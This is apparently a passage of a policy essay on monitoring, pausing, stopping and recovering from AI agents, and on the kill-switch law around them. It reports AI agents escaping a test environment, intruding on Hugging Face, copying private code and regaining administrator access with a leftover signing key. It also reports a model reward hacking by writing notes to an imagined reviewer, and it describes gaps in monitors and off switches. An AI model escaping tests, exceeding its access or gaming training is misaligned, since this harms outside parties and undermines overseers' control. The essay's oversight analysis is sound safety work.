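OpenAI made both findings in hindsight. It designed the test after learning how the agents had behaved, and used that knowledge to make its monitors better at detecting the behaviour. A monitor tuned on a known incident will usually perform better on that incident than on a new one. Wijk and colleagues did not check these claims, which were outside the scope of their investigation.

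Pachocki's explanation suggests that developers could improve monitoring by deciding what to monitor based on what an agent can reach, as well as how capable people think it is. OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation that involves tools, but only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, it has required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored its internal coding agents and some high-risk evaluations, but for most evaluations it only ran automatic reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

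### Who decides, and how quickly

A different rule might have changed OpenAI's decision of 27 June to let the test continue, but more accurate monitoring would not have, because the responders already understood what the agents were doing.

Under OpenAI's new rule, the most severe alerts page its safety, security and research teams at any hour. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so it could take an hour to get from detection to a pause. On 19 July, responders began stopping the agents five and a half hours after the first alert. The new rule would have cut that to half an hour if the alert had counted as severe.

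The rule's main advantage is that uncertainty now leads to a pause. In June the responders knew the alert was genuine, so under the rule they would have had no grounds to let the run continue. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, so a person or program still has to judge severity correctly. It would also be hard to apply the rule to every alert. In the invented example, about 42 alarms arrive every hour, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take seven people working around the clock.

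When the classifier in Anthropic's system for evaluations detects that a model is trying to break out of a test environment, or has unexpectedly obtained internet access, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Nobody has to review the alarm first, so a false alarm interrupts a run but puts nobody under time pressure. In the example, false alarms would end 1,000 harmless runs out of a million. That hardly matters for tests that can be restarted, but it matters much more if an agent is halfway through paying staff. Automatic stopping therefore seems the better default for tests, while agents doing real work need a safe place to pause.

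OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

Other developers are hard to compare in such detail. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind plans its security as if a powerful agent might be an untrustworthy insider. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on private information about monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. Each company could also withhold information or leave the exercise without a public announcement.

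A quick decision to stop an agent is of limited use if detection is slow. Anthropic began reviewing its past cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. The earliest incident dated from April.

OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. These powers should probably belong to different people. At the office, anyone in the finance team might be allowed to pause the agent, while only the finance director could restart it. Giving everyone a permanent veto over each payment would block many good payments, but an unnecessary pause may delay them by only an hour or so.

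### What a stop costs

A stop has to cover everything the agent is using. For the expenses agent, this means ending the program that runs the loop, cancelling the agent's passwords and having the bank hold any payments still in progress. OpenAI took more than a week to find every version of its research model. It is now building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task.

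Precautionary pauses have caused the most disruption so far. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development for safety. The pause was partly a response to the intrusion, but OpenAI's safety policy also required one once the company judged that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

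Stopping on 27 June would have done much less harm, because it would mainly have delayed a test. But the delay would have fallen on OpenAI, whereas much of the damage from continuing fell on Hugging Face. A company in this position has too little reason to stop, even if its staff are careful, which is a good argument for outside rules.

Customers may also suffer if a developer shuts down a model they depend on. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about government shutdown orders. If the expenses agent stopped working on the last day of the month, the firm would need an older model or someone who still knew how to fill in the sheet. A firm with such a backup can also stop its own agents more readily.

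### Copies that no single switch can reach

A developer's off switch stops only the copies that the developer runs. After July, OpenAI moved its research model's weights to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. These steps would not have affected any copy that someone had already taken.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer has no way to switch it off. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as its July agents.

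This means that no single switch could stop every dangerous agent. Switches are still useful, because an agent usually needs someone else's systems to do much damage. A bank can freeze an agent's account and a cloud company can close one, whichever model the agent runs on. Hugging Face shut out the July agents before it knew which model they ran on, but only after they had copied its private code. Smaller targets may lack the skill to do the same. Open-weight models therefore shift much of the work of controlling agents from developers to everyone an agent might reach.

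### Recovery

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. If the expenses agent has set up a monthly payment to the wrong person, the bank will keep making it after the agent is off. Recovery means finding any such arrangements still in place, replacing any passwords the agent has seen, telling the people affected and correcting whatever allowed the mistake.

Material that agents leave behind can cause trouble later, as it did at OpenAI. The July agents left a signing key and the code for using it in a part of the package server that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found both and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the original agents would not have prevented this, because the other agents did not need their help. OpenAI later wiped the affected machines and rebuilt the whole cluster.

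A company should also preserve evidence before it cleans up. When responders took the package server offline in early July, they kept a copy of its storage. But OpenAI resumed the tests before the people in charge understood the message board, and the agents were soon back online. A company should probably work out what went wrong, as well as fix it, before restarting. OpenAI now reviews each kind of work separately before resuming it.

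Sometimes the model itself needs repair. In February, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a version from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments that had led to the behaviour. A developer can do this only if it keeps earlier versions and notices the problem early enough to know which one to restore.

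METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, those researchers should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, neither of which the outside investigation of the July intrusion covered.

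### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the system and stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants, but an agent that only fills in an expenses sheet probably falls outside it.

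The human oversight duty does not apply yet. It was among the duties to be delayed under the original proposal to amend the Act, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* states that the final amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties by 12 or 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. A recruitment system that goes on sale in November 2027 will have to comply only if its developer later modifies it substantially, though one meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

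The amendment also gives more power to the EU's AI Office, which will supervise systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. These developers will report serious incidents to the office, so it may notice patterns that separate national authorities would miss.

US federal law does not require reporting on internal models or incidents involving them, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by IAPS, a Washington think tank. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not obliged to publish such a detailed account of the intrusion.

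The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a reporting duty and a power to order shutdowns. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Kill Switch Act including Artificial Intelligence authority governance* lists it as under deliberation. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from providing very large AI systems to others. They would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop a model from running and shut it down altogether. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version.

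After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a company to take any of the steps it was required to be able to take. The company could appeal within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, which investigators would need.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill's kill switch as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the text of the bill, however, the Secretary could give an order only after an incident had occurred, not on the basis of a credible danger alone. The incident would also not have to be a catastrophe, since the definition includes a model that conceals its actions from a monitor or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.

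Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face intrusion in support of the bill, but the bill might not have covered it. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test, although a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The bill also concerns systems that a company makes available to others, whereas the research model behind most of the attack was for internal use only. These gaps may be accidental, because the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion. Homeland Security could adjust which companies and systems the bill covers, but Congress would have to change the exclusion for testing.

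Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI took at least 29 days to contact the Australian agency after recording the Medicare breach. Such a deadline would speed up reports of incidents a company knows about, but it would not help with incidents the company has missed, such as the activity on RubyGems that outsiders found first.
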